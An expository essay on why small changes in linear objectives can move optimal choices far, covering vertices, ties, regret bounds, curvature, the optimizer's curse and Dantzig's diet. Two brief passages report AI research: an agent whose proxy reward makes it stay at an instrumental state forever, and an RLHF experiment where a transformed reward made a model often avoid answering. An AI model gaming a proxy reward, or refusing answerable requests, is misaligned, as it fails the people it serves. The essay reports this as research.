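# Why small changes in a linear objective can move the best choice a long way

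## Linear objectives, corners and ties

Linear programming is mathematical optimisation in which both the goal and the limits are linear. The task is to choose several quantities, such as hectares of each crop or megawatts from each power station, so that a weighted sum of them is as large as possible, or as small as possible if the sum is a cost. The limits are inequalities such as "these two quantities add up to at most 10". Planners use linear programming for energy systems, transport routes and prices.

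The weights in the sum are usually prices, costs, forecasts or judgements of importance, and people rarely know them exactly. In a linear problem, most small changes in the weights do not change the best choice, but a few move it a long way.

*Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters* (Istace, Derval and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small electricity network whose planner must decide how much solar capacity and battery storage to install. Grid prices and investment costs are the weights in the objective. A forecast of total cost is of limited use to the planner, who also needs to know how the best capacities change with prices.

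### Why some vertex is always optimal

With two quantities x₁ and x₂, a linear objective has the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. One more unit of x₁ adds w₁ to the total however much x₁ there already is, so the objective has no curvature and marginal value never falls.

The feasible set is the set of choices that satisfy the constraints. When the constraints are linear and the set is bounded, it is a polytope, which is a polygon in two dimensions and a flat-faced solid in three. A vertex is a corner of the polytope, a feasible point that is not a weighted average of other feasible points with nonnegative weights. An edge is a straight piece of the boundary that joins two vertices, and vertices joined by an edge are adjacent.

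A small example is to maximise w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ + x₂ is at most 10 and each variable lies between 0 and 8. The feasible set is a square with one corner cut off. Its five vertices are (0, 0), (8, 0), (8, 2), (2, 8) and (0, 8).

A polytope is a bounded region defined by a finite list of linear inequalities. Equivalently, it is the set of all weighted averages of a finite list of points (Black and Xue, 2026, *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*). The second description gives a short proof that some vertex is optimal. Any feasible point x is a weighted average of the vertices. Because the objective is linear, its value at x is the same weighted average of its values at the vertices. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best vertex is at least as good as x.

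For example, the point (5, 5) is half of the vertex (8, 2) plus half of the vertex (2, 8). With weights (1.01, 1), the objective is 10.08 at (8, 2) and 10.02 at (2, 8). At (5, 5) it is 10.05, halfway between those two values.

A point in the middle of an edge can also be optimal. The objective's value at a mixture of vertices is a weighted average of its values at those vertices, and an average can equal its largest member only if every member with a positive share is equally large. So if a mixture is optimal, all the vertices in it are optimal too, and so is every other mixture of those vertices.

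### Optimality regions and ties

The best choice is (8, 2) at weights (1.01, 1) and (2, 8) at weights (1, 1.01). A change of about 0.014 in the weights therefore moves the choice by about 8.5, the length of the edge between the two vertices.

We can see where such moves happen by finding, for each vertex, the weights that make it optimal. This set of weights is the vertex's optimality region, which geometers call the normal cone. Black and Xue give a rule for finding it. Each constraint that holds with equality at the vertex has a vector of coefficients, and the region consists of all sums of non-negative multiples of these vectors. At (8, 2) the constraints are x₁ ≤ 8, with coefficients (1, 0), and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, with coefficients (1, 1), so the region is the set of weights with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0. The same rule gives the other four regions.

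| Vertex | Optimal when | Value at weights (1.01, 1) | Value at weights (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2) | w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ 0 | 10.08 | 10.02 |
| (2, 8) | w₂ ≥ w₁ ≥ 0 | 10.02 | 10.08 |
| (8, 0) | w₁ ≥ 0 ≥ w₂ | 8.08 | 8.00 |
| (0, 8) | w₂ ≥ 0 ≥ w₁ | 8.00 | 8.08 |
| (0, 0) | both weights ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each region is a cone, meaning that if it contains a pair of weights, it also contains every positive multiple of that pair. Doubling both weights, for example, doubles every value and doesn't change the ranking. Only the direction of the weights affects the choice, so a "small change" means one that is small relative to the size of the weights.

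The five regions cover the whole plane and overlap only along their boundaries, and the same holds in general. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) includes a proof that only vertices have full-dimensional regions, and that weights in the interior of a region have a single optimal point.

A tie is a weight vector on a boundary between regions, where two or more vertices are optimal, as is every mixture of them. In the example, all weights with w₁ = w₂ > 0 are ties between (8, 2) and (2, 8), and the entire edge joining those vertices is optimal. All points on that edge have the same objective value, so the one a computer returns depends on its algorithm. Ties fill only finitely many flat pieces of the space of weights, so weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution would almost never land exactly on one. But they can easily land close to one,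 and a small error can then cause a vertex switch, a change in the optimal vertex because the weights have crossed a tie.

How much a vertex switch matters depends on how much worse one of the two choices is. The usual measure is regret, the true value of the best choice minus the true value of the choice made with the wrong objective. *Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (Othman El Balghiti and colleagues, 2019) studies regret when a program predicts the weights, optimises with the predictions, and is scored using the true weights. If the true weights are (1.01, 1) and the decision-maker uses (1, 1.01), the regret is only 10.08 − 10.02 = 0.06, even though the choice moves 8.5 units.

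### How far the weights are from the nearest tie

Away from ties, a change in the weights does not change the best choice if it is smaller than the distance from the weight vector to the nearest tie. El Balghiti and colleagues introduced this distance as a measure, and *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (Liu, Grigas and colleagues, 2023) restates its formula. Each rival vertex has a ratio, which is the amount by which the best vertex beats it divided by the straight-line distance between the two vertices. The smallest of these ratios is the distance to the nearest tie.

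For weights (1.01, 1), the vertex (8, 2) is optimal and (2, 8) is second best. Their values differ by 0.06 and the vertices are 8.49 apart, so the nearest tie is 0.06 / 8.49 ≈ 0.007 away. For weights (3, 1), (8, 2) is still optimal, but its value is now 12 higher than that of (2, 8), so the tie between them is 12 / 8.49 ≈ 1.41 away. The tie with (8, 0) is closer, at a distance of 2 / 2 = 1, because the values differ by 2 and the vertices are 2 apart. Any change in the weights (3, 1) smaller than 1 therefore leaves the choice at (8, 2). Liu and colleagues prove more generally that two weight vectors lead to the same decision if the distance between them is less than the larger of their two distances to a tie.

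For a given gap in value, the division by length means that a smaller error in the weights is enough to make a more distant rival vertex optimal. This is because the same change in the weights can alter the gap between two choices more when the choices differ by more.

Liu and colleagues use this distance to decide when to collect more data. They consider a retailer that sets individual prices and can pay for surveys to learn what each customer would buy. Under their algorithm, the retailer pays for a survey only when the predicted weights lie close to a tie. If the prediction is far enough from every tie, better information about that customer would not change the price.

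### What counts as a distant choice

When the objective crosses a single tie, the best choice normally moves to an adjacent vertex, because two optimality regions share a full-sized wall if and only if their vertices are adjacent (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026, *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*). The best choice then jumps the length of the edge between the two vertices, and the wall is perpendicular to that edge.

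"Distant" here means that no fixed multiple of the change in the weights can bound how far the best choice moves. That distance depends on the shape of the feasible set, not on the size of the change in the weights. In the example, when the weights go from (1 + δ, 1) to (1, 1 + δ), the choice moves 8.49 for every positive δ. That is 600 times the change in the weights when δ is 0.01 and 60,000 times when δ is 0.0001.

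Some jumps are short. If w₁ is positive and w₂ falls from just above zero to just below it, the choice moves 2 units, from (8, 2) to (8, 0). A polygon with a hundred short sides would produce many small jumps. Distance also depends on units. If x₁ is in tonnes and x₂ in hours, a distance of 8.49 has no meaning until someone decides how many hours count as much as a tonne.

The rule about adjacent vertices has exceptions where three or more regions meet. For example, if three variables each lie between 0 and 1, the feasible set is a cube. With weights (1, 0.01, 0.01), the best vertex is (1, 1, 1). With weights (1, −0.01, −0.01), it is the vertex (1, 0, 0), diagonally across a face of the cube. The straight path between these weights passes through the weights (1, 0, 0), where four regions meet, and the best choice skips the two vertices in between. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues note that such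 meeting places have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of weights, so a path rarely hits one exactly. A path that passes nearby can still cross several ties in quick succession, which looks the same as a single jump if only the start and end are compared.

According to Black and Xue, when the objective moves along a typical straight path, the optimal set is always either a single vertex or a single edge, and the best choice moves along the edges of the polytope. These switches between neighbouring vertices can add up to a great deal of movement. Black and Xue construct polytopes, each with a starting objective, for which every straight path through that objective visits a number of vertices that grows exponentially with the dimension. With 21 variables and 862 constraints, every such path visits more than 500,000 vertices. These polytopes are purpose-built worst cases, and Black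 and Xue point to results for network-flow problems in which randomly perturbing the direction in which the weights move is enough to keep the number manageable.

### The same feasible set with curvature

If the marginal value of each quantity instead falls by 0.01 with every unit chosen, the objective becomes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ − 0.005(x₁² + x₂²), on the same feasible set as in the two-variable example. Using the full 10 units is still best, and the best split makes the two marginal values equal, so x₁ − x₂ = (w₁ − w₂) / 0.01. Weights (1.01, 1) give (5.5, 4.5), and weights (1, 1.01) give (4.5, 5.5). The choice moves by 1.4 units, compared with 8.5 under the linear objective.

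This objective is strictly concave, meaning its value at the midpoint of any two different points is higher than the average of its values at those points. This guarantees a unique best point, because if two points tied for best, their midpoint would be feasible and better than both.

When the best point is unique, it changes continuously with the weights. As the weights approach a limit, any point that the best choices settle on is optimal for the limiting weights. If only one point is optimal there, the best choices must converge to it. With a linear objective, the points they settle on are still optimal, but at a tie a whole edge of points is optimal. The best choice can therefore converge to opposite ends of the edge, depending on the side from which the weights approach the tie.

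Continuous movement can still be fast. If an objective is strongly concave, with curvature of at least m everywhere, the best choice moves by at most the change in the weights divided by m. In the example, m is 0.01 and the choice moves by exactly this bound, 0.014 / 0.01 = 1.4. With m at 0.001, the same two weight vectors would give (8, 2) and (2, 8) again. The choice would pass through every point of the edge between them as w₁ − w₂ went from 0.006 to −0.006, a range so small that the curvature would be hard to tell apart from none.

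The jumps require flat edges in the feasible set as well as a linear objective, so curvature in the feasible set can also prevent them. If the feasible set were a disc of radius 5 around the origin, the best point would be where the direction of the weights meets the circle. Changing the weights from (1.01, 1) to (1, 1.01) would then move the best point by only 0.05.

### The best value does not jump

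The best attainable value is continuous in the weights. For any fixed choice x, a change in the weights alters the value by at most the size of the change times the distance of x from the origin. Since the feasible set is bounded, that distance has a maximum, which is 8.25 in the example. The value of every choice, and therefore the best value, changes by at most 8.25 times the size of the change in the weights. The same bound holds if the objective includes a curved term that does not depend on the weights.

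For linear objectives, the best value is the largest of finitely many linear functions, one for each vertex, so it is convex and piecewise linear along any straight path of weights. (Istace and colleagues, who minimise costs, state the corresponding result that the best value is continuous, concave and piecewise linear.) With weights (1 + t, 1) and t near zero, the best value is 10 + 8t when t is positive and 10 + 2t when t is negative. The two pieces meet at 10, and their slopes, 8 and 2, are the amounts of x₁ in the two optimal choices. A jump in the choice appears in the best value only as a kink, which someone who tracks the value alone could easily miss.

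Istace and colleagues also show that the jump depends on requiring the exact optimum. In one of their examples, (3, 1) is the unique best choice until the weights reach a tie. At the tie, the whole edge from (3, 1) to (0, 0) is optimal, so the smallest optimal value of x₁ drops from 3 to 0. They then consider the near-optimal set, which contains all feasible choices whose value is within a stated margin of the best, and prove that it changes continuously with the weights for any positive margin.

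In the two-variable example, moving t units from x₁ to x₂ along the edge from (8, 2) lowers the objective by t(w₁ − w₂). With a margin of 0.03, the near-optimal set at weights (1.01, 1) extends halfway along the edge, to (5, 5). At weights (1.005, 1), it already includes (2, 8), well before that vertex becomes the best.

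## Splitting a budget and the cost of a wrong weight

The best attainable value never jumps as the weights change, but someone who optimises with slightly wrong weights can get a worse result. How much worse depends on whether the true objective is curved and whether the model used to make the decision is curved too.

In a simple case, a planner divides a budget of 1 between two projects, giving a share x to project A and the remaining 1 − x to project B. The planner has a model of what each share is worth and chooses the split that is best under the model. The regret is the true value lost by choosing this split instead of the one that is actually best.

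### A linear truth and a linear model

Suppose the true value is 0.49x + 0.51(1 − x). The best split gives everything to B and is worth 0.51. A planner who swaps the weights, using 0.51 for A and 0.49 for B, gives everything to A, which is worth 0.49. The whole budget is in the wrong project, but the regret is only 0.02, about 4% of the best value.

A short argument shows that this holds generally. Let w be the true weights, ŵ the planner's weights, x* the best choice and x̂ the planner's choice. The regret is w·(x* − x̂), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Because x̂ is best under ŵ, the quantity ŵ·(x* − x̂) is zero or negative, so subtracting it cannot make the total smaller:

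regret ≤ (w − ŵ)·(x* − x̂) ≤ ‖w − ŵ‖ × ‖x* − x̂‖

The regret is therefore at most the weight error times the distance jumped (the first-order bound). In the example, the weight error has length 0.028 and the jump 1.41, so the bound is 0.04, twice the actual loss. The bound equals the actual loss if the planner's weights are 0.5 and 0.5 and the planner breaks the tie in favour of A.

With the truth held fixed, the loss is all or nothing. It is zero until the planner's weights cross the tie and 0.02 from then on, even if the planner's weights are 0.9 and 0.1. An error of less than 0.01 in each weight can cause a loss only if the true weights are closer to the tie than 0.49 and 0.51, and there the wrong project is less bad. The worst possible loss therefore shrinks in proportion to the error, although the jump stays at 1.41. (Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues show that the loss averaged over many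 decisions shrinks faster, with the square of the error, because small errors rarely cross a tie.)

Putting everything into one project can be the right decision. Suppose the planner believes that only one project will succeed, with a 51% chance that it is A. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that, when the true weights are uncertain, the avoidable part of the expected regret depends only on their average given what the decision-maker knows. Here the averages are 0.51 and 0.49, so funding only A is best. An even split would be safer, but a planner who would give up expected return for that safety does not have a linear objective.

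The first-order bound is reassuring only if the weight error is small compared with what the choices are worth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that does not meet this condition. The agent's true reward is very large at its final goal, but the agent can be there only a small fraction of the time. If a proxy reward also slightly rewards an instrumental goal, a state useful only as a step toward the final goal, the best policy under the proxy is to stay in that state forever.

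For example, suppose the agent can spend 1% of its time at the goal, where the reward is 300, and the rest in states with zero reward, for an average of 3. Or it can stay at the instrumental state, where the true reward is −1. If the proxy sets that reward to 4, staying there has the higher proxy average, but the true average falls from 3 to −1, a loss of 4. The weight error of 5 is under 2% of the largest weight, but it exceeds the best policy's average reward.

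### A curved truth and a curved model

Now suppose both projects have diminishing returns and the true value is 0.5√x + 0.5√(1 − x). The marginal value of money in A is 0.25/√x, which falls as A gets more. The best split is even, with a value of 0.707.

The planner knows about the square roots but uses weights of 0.53 and 0.47. Under this model, marginal values are equal when the shares are proportional to the squares of the weights, so A gets 0.53² / (0.53² + 0.47²) ≈ 0.56. The true value of that split is about 0.7058, a loss of about 0.0013, or 0.2%.

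The loss is so small because the true value is flat around the even split. Moving a little money from B to A gains almost as much as it loses, and the difference grows with the square of the amount moved. The amount moved is roughly proportional to the weight error.

The same reasoning works for any convex feasible set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points. Let F be the true objective, strongly concave with curvature at least m. Suppose that at the planner's choice x̂, the planner's marginal values differ from the true ones, ∇F(x̂), by a vector ε of length e. Let d be the distance between x̂ and x*.

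1. Because F bends downwards at a rate of at least m, F(x*) ≤ F(x̂) + ∇F(x̂)·(x* − x̂) − (m/2)d².
2. Because x̂ is best under the model, a small step from x̂ towards x* cannot raise the model's value, so (∇F(x̂) + ε)·(x* − x̂) ≤ 0. It follows that ∇F(x̂)·(x* − x̂) is at most e × d.
3. Putting these together, the regret F(x*) − F(x̂) is at most ed − (m/2)d². This expression is largest when d = e/m, where it equals e²/(2m).

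In this second-order bound, e is the size of the weight error if the objective is a weighted sum plus a fixed curved term. In the square-root example, the weights multiply curved functions, so e must be calculated at the chosen split. At x = 0.56, the planner's estimate of the gain from moving money from B to A is off by 0.0427. The curvature is smallest at the even split, where it is 0.707. The bound is then 0.0427² / (2 × 0.707) ≈ 0.00129, barely above the actual loss of 0.00127.

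### The envelope argument in economics

Economists reached the same result by asking what happens when people fail to react to a change. Suppose the true weights move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.53 and 0.47, but the planner keeps the even split. The best attainable value is now 0.7084 and the even split yields 0.7071, so the planner loses about 0.0013 by not adjusting. According to the envelope theorem, the best value initially changes at the same rate whether or not the choice adjusts. For small changes, the gain from adjusting is roughly proportional to the square of the change.

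In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of "near-rational" behaviour on this argument. They called behaviour near-rational if the person or firm loses only a second-order amount by it. It interested them because it can have first-order effects on the economy as a whole even when each firm loses almost nothing.

*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the idea to competitive markets. In a fully classical economy, a rise in demand raises prices and leaves output unchanged. If some firms respond by hiring and producing more, they depart only slightly from their best policy, but total output rises and falls with demand.

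In the budget example, the planner with weights of 0.53 and 0.47 loses 0.2% of the value, while project A receives 12% more money than it should and project B 12% less. The second-order bound limits only the loss in F. It doesn't protect people who depend on project B, because the change in their funding is first-order.

### A curved truth and a linear model

The true value is still 0.5√x + 0.5√(1 − x), but suppose the planner models it as 0.53x + 0.47(1 − x). The planner now gives the whole budget to A. That allocation is worth 0.5 instead of 0.707, a loss of 29%.

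Better weights do not help. The table compares two planners who use the same weights, but only one includes the square roots in the model.

| Weights for A and B | Share to A, curved model | Loss, curved model | Share to A, linear model | Loss, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501, 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.0002% | 1 | 29% |
| 0.53, 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.2% | 1 | 29% |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.69 | 2% | 1 | 29% |
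| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.94 | 14% | 1 | 29% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 29% | 1 | 29% |

A planner using the curved model would have to ignore project B entirely to lose as much as a planner using the linear model loses with nearly perfect weights. When the weights are exactly 0.5 and 0.5, all splits tie in the linear model, so it doesn't favour an even split over giving one project the whole budget.

The error here comes from the form of the objective rather than the weights, because the model is linear and the true objective is curved. When all the money is in A, the true marginal value of A is 0.25 and the true marginal value of B, which gets no money, is infinite. The linear model puts them at 0.53 and 0.47. The second-order bound depends on the error in marginal values at the chosen point, and at this corner that error is infinite however accurate the weights are.

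A linear model like this can come from careful measurement. At an even split, the true marginal value of each project is 0.354. A planner who measured these values there would get the right answer for small changes around that split. But if the planner wrongly assumes that the values are the same at every split, the slightest measurement error sends the whole budget to one project.

If the true objective F has curvature of at least m and its best point is x*, any choice at distance d from x* loses at least (m/2)d². (To first order, moving away from x* cannot gain anything, and the curvature subtracts at least this much.) More curvature therefore means a larger loss from a given distance, whereas in the second-order bound, where m is in the denominator, it means a smaller loss from a given error. Extreme choices do the most harm here because the best choice is a mixture, the linear model leads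 to a corner far from it, and this minimum loss grows with the square of the distance.

The loss at the corner depends on how strongly returns diminish. If the value of each project grew with the 0.9th power of its funding instead of the square root, returns would be nearly constant and the loss would be only 7%. If value grew with the logarithm of funding, a project with no money would be worth minus infinity and the loss would have no limit.

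The opposite error is milder in this example. Suppose the truth is linear and the planner has the correct weights but wrongly puts square roots in the model. The planner then spreads money that should all go to one project. This loses at most about 11% of the best value, whatever the weights. Using a linear model with the correct weights when the truth has square roots can lose up to 29%.

Checking a linear model against experience may not reveal the problem. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) gives a general two-part bound on the regret from optimising any proxy objective. The first part is the most by which the proxy overestimates the true value of any choice. The second part adds a choice's shortfall from the best to the amount by which the proxy underestimates that choice, and uses the smallest such total for any one choice. This part is small if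 there is at least one good choice that the proxy does not underestimate much.

For the linear planner with weights of 0.53 and 0.47, the largest overestimate is 0.03, at the corner where A gets everything. The other part of the loss is 0.177, which brings the total to 0.207. The work on pessimism emphasises that one large overestimate can be enough for a large regret, but here no choice is overvalued by more than 0.03. The linear model instead undervalues mixtures, putting the even split at 0.5 when its true value is 0.707. A planner who tried funding only A and then only B would not discover this, because the model is almost correct in both cases.

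### What more data can correct

More data usually reduces errors in the weights, but it may not reduce errors that come from choosing the wrong form of model. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) splits regret into a part caused by the wrong model, which would remain with unlimited data, and a part caused by estimation error, which shrinks as the number of observations n grows.

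The analysis compares two methods. In estimate-then-optimise, the analyst fits the model to the data and then optimises with it. In integrated estimation and optimisation, the analyst chooses the model's parameters by how well the resulting decisions perform. When the model is wrong, the part of the loss due to estimation error shrinks like 1/√n under the first method and like 1/n under the second. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so this loss is first-order in the error under the first method and second-order under the second. The integrated method does better for the same reason that the envelope theorem holds. Its parameters settle where the decisions perform as well as the model allows, and small deviations from that point reduce performance only slightly.

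The part of the loss caused by the wrong model is also never larger under the integrated method. But the method can only choose among decisions that the model can produce. Except at a tie, a linear model of the two projects leads to one corner or the other, each worth 0.5, so the planner loses the full 29% under both methods.

Some kinds of data cannot reveal the missing information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) considers developers who learn what people value by asking them which of two responses they prefer. The probability that a person prefers one response depends on the difference in value between the two, but not in proportion to it, so two groups can produce identical average results while differing in total welfare.

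Suppose, as is common, that these probabilities follow a logistic curve. Three people who are indifferent between responses A and B will choose A half the time. In a second group, one person values A more by 10 units and two people value B more by 1.1 units each. The first person almost always chooses A and the other two choose it a quarter of the time, so A again wins half the comparisons, even though it is better by 7.8 units in total. Comparisons pooled this way can't distinguish the two groups, however many are collected.

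In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the form of an objective helps in practice. Developers often train a language model on the sum of several reward scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. A very helpful but dangerous response can then get the same total as a safe and adequately helpful one. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that improvements should count for less once a score is satisfactory, and that very low scores should count more heavily against a response.

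They trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on two such scores. For the comparison model, they added the scores. For the other, they first replaced the harmlessness score r with ln(r + 1) when it was positive and doubled it when it was negative. A larger language model then judged the responses. Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. With ties counted as half a win, the harmlessness figure was 61%.

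These results favour the concave form, but most of the gain came from its steeper penalty for low scores and little from its smooth curvature. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the logarithm and kept the doubling, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they removed the doubling and kept the logarithm, helpfulness dropped severely because the model often avoided answering. The experiment also doesn't show a linear objective pushing the best choice to a corner, because both versions included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which adds its own curvature.

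### Where the second-order bound stops helping

Even with the right form, e²/(2m) is small only if e is small and m is not. To see the effect of m, we can return to the example where the true weights are 0.49 and 0.51 and the planner has them reversed, and subtract a penalty of (m/2)(x − ½)² for uneven splits from both the true objective and the planner's. The planner's error in the marginal value of moving money is 0.04.

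With m = 1, the planner gives A a share of 0.52 when the best share is 0.48, and the loss is 0.0008. With m = 0.1, the planner gives A 0.7 when the best share is 0.3, and the loss is 0.008. With m = 0.04, the planner gives A everything when the best share is 0, and the loss is 0.02, the same as without curvature. If m falls further, the loss stays at 0.02 while the second-order bound, e²/(2m), grows without limit. Once the error exceeds m times the length of the feasible set, the curvature is too weak for the second-order bound to be informative, and the first-order bound applies instead.

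A weighted sum of objectives can have weak curvature even when one of them is strongly curved. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) studies how errors in estimated parameters affect the minimiser of such a sum. One of its guarantees requires only one objective to be strongly convex (the counterpart of strongly concave when minimising). But that objective contributes curvature in proportion to its weight. If its weight is 0.01, the sum may have only a hundredth of that objective's curvature, which makes the second-order bound a hundred times larger.

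Large errors are a problem even when m is large, because a squared error grows quickly. In the square-root example, using weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.53 and 0.47 makes the weight error ten times larger and the loss about 80 times larger.

Leaving a quantity out of the model gives it a weight of 0, which is often a large error. Suppose a third project, C, has the same square-root returns and the same true weight of 0.5 as the others. The best plan gives each project a third of the budget and is worth 0.866. A planner whose model omits C splits the money evenly between A and B, which is worth 0.707, a loss of 18%. The planner has the right form and exact weights for A and B, but its weight for C is off by 0.5. If C's true weight were only 0.1, omitting it would reduce the plan's value by 1%.

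## Dantzig's diet and the effect of one wrong coefficient

A planner can check every weight by hand for three projects but usually not for hundreds of foods, and one wrong weight in a linear objective can determine most of the answer. The best-known example comes from George Dantzig, who devised the simplex method, an algorithm that solves linear programs by moving from vertex to vertex.

### The cheapest adequate diet

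In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) asked how cheaply a person could buy enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. In this diet problem, the weights are food prices and the constraints are the nutrient requirements. Stigler had no way to find the exact optimum, but he worked out a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices. In 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to solve the problem as a test of the simplex method. Dantzig (1990) reports in *The Diet Problem* that their answer was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's.

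Both diets contain wheat flour, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) gives the fifth food as evaporated milk in Stigler's diet and beef liver in the optimal one. The diets differ in cost by 0.6%, but only Stigler's is vegetarian. *The Stigler diet*, a blog post, reports that at 1945 prices pancake flour and pork liver replace the milk and beans.

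These menus are short because they are vertices. With n foods, at least n constraints must hold with equality at a vertex. If there are eight nutrient requirements, the other equalities must come from foods whose amount is zero, so at most eight foods can appear. Smith (1961), in *The Diet Problem Revisited*, minimised calories under eight requirements and got a daily diet of haddock, lettuce, turnip tops and wheat germ, with 349.06 calories. The second-best diet had 349.28, with cabbage instead of wheat germ and 66 lettuce leaves instead of 40. If the wheat germ in the first diet had contained 0.23 more calories than Smith assumed, the second diet would have had fewer calories than the first.

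### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s, when Dantzig worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to plan his meals with RAND's computer. He limited the diet to under 1,500 calories a day and, because dieters are always hungry, made fullness the objective instead of cost. He measured a food's fullness as its weight minus the weight of its water. He entered data on more than 500 foods.

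The first menu was strange but edible, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water, so all of its weight counted towards fullness. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food. The next menu called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He dissolved four in a cup of hot water, took a sip and had to spit it out. The model had no limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people have enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a maximum of three cubes a day and later wrote that this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

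The next menu included two pounds of bran. Dantzig's wife, Anne, would allow only a couple of cupfuls, so he capped bran too. The computer then returned almost the same menu, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne took some ideas from the menus and put him on a diet of her own, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig published this story almost forty years later, without the model's data, and the amounts may not be exact. For 500 gallons of vinegar to fit under the calorie limit, the model's figure for vinegar must have been at most 3 calories per gallon, but real vinegar has several hundred. Either the calorie figure was also wrong or the story overstates the number of gallons.

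### Why the menus were extreme

In Dantzig's objective, the two-hundredth bouillon cube adds as much fullness as the first. If calories were the only limit, the best menu would be a single food, the one with the most dry weight per calorie, eaten up to the calorie limit. Nutrient requirements bring in other foods, but only the constraints limit how much of a favoured food the menu includes. Smith noted that if he maximised calories instead of minimising them, his problem would have no finite answer.

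This can happen with accurate data. A bouillon cube is almost all dry matter, so its fullness score may have been correct. The model went wrong because it counted salt as filling and had no limit on salt intake.

The vinegar appeared in the diet because of a data error. Ordinary vinegar is about 95% water, so the entry overstated its dry weight roughly twentyfold. Under a linear objective, an overstatement like this has no effect until the food scores better than the alternatives, and then the diet includes as much of it as the constraints allow. The first-order bound on regret is little help here, because the error and the jump are both very large.

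Dantzig caused the switch from bran to molasses by changing a constraint, not a coefficient in the objective. The rest of the menu hardly changed, so he concluded that the two foods had similar nutritional contents. When two foods are such close substitutes, a small error in the fullness value of one could make it replace the other completely. The diet would be only slightly less filling, but the person eating it would certainly notice the different food.

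### Why the search finds errors in a food's favour

When a program searches for the best food, it is more likely to put a food on the menu if the data overstate how filling that food is. If the data understate it, the food is less likely to appear, and nobody notices the error. Errors in the data therefore do not cancel out.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this causes disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The option with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value was overestimated. A decision-maker who doesn't adjust the estimates should therefore expect the chosen option to turn out worse than its estimate.

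To see how large the effect is, suppose that n options have the same true value and that their estimates have independent normal errors. The winning estimate is then the largest of n random draws. Measured in standard deviations of the error, it exceeds the true value on average by

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula has this form because any of the n draws can be the largest, and the other n − 1 must then fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general version that also covers the second largest draw, the third largest and so on.

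With three options, the average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations. With 30 it is about 2, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. With 500 it is about 3.04. So if 500 foods were equally filling, the one that looked best would on average look about three standard deviations more filling than it was.

Removing that food would not solve the problem. By the same formula, the second-ranked food is overrated by about 2.7 standard deviations on average and the tenth by about 2.1, so someone who removes suspicious foods one at a time may have to remove many.

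The overestimate is smaller when the options really differ. In a correction to their article, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options, the average disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54 if each is one standard deviation better than the next, and to 0.21 if the gap is two standard deviations. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in the simulation.) But a mistake like the one about vinegar can be much larger than a normal distribution would make likely, and the search readily finds such mistakes.

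Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value one would have expected before seeing it, with larger adjustments for unreliable estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that a paper its writer co-wrote a year after Smith and Winkler's uses the same kind of hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

If true values vary as much as the errors do, for example, the adjustment halves each estimate's distance from the average. This makes the forecast for the winning option more realistic. But if all the estimates are equally reliable, their ranking doesn't change, so the same option wins. The objective also stays linear, so a diet planner who used the adjustment would still get a menu at a corner of the feasible region.

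### Capping foods or making fullness diminish

Dantzig fixed his model by capping the amounts of individual foods. He could instead have made each further unit of a food add less fullness than the last. To compare the two fixes, suppose a dieter has 15 portions of 100 calories each to divide among bran, molasses and potatoes, which provide 40, 39 and 30 units of fullness per portion. The first fix allows at most 6 portions of any food. Under the second, each portion of a food adds 2 fewer units of fullness than the one before.

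| Fullness entered for bran, molasses, potatoes | Linear | Linear with caps | Diminishing fullness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 39, 30 | 15, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 3 | 6.8, 6.3, 1.8 |
| 39, 40, 30 | 0, 15, 0 | 6, 6, 3 | 6.3, 6.8, 1.8 |
| 40, 39, 150 | 0, 0, 15 | 6, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 15 |

The second row swaps the values for bran and molasses. The whole menu changes under the linear objective, but only half a portion moves from one food to the other with diminishing fullness. Nothing changes with caps, because both foods are already at their limits.

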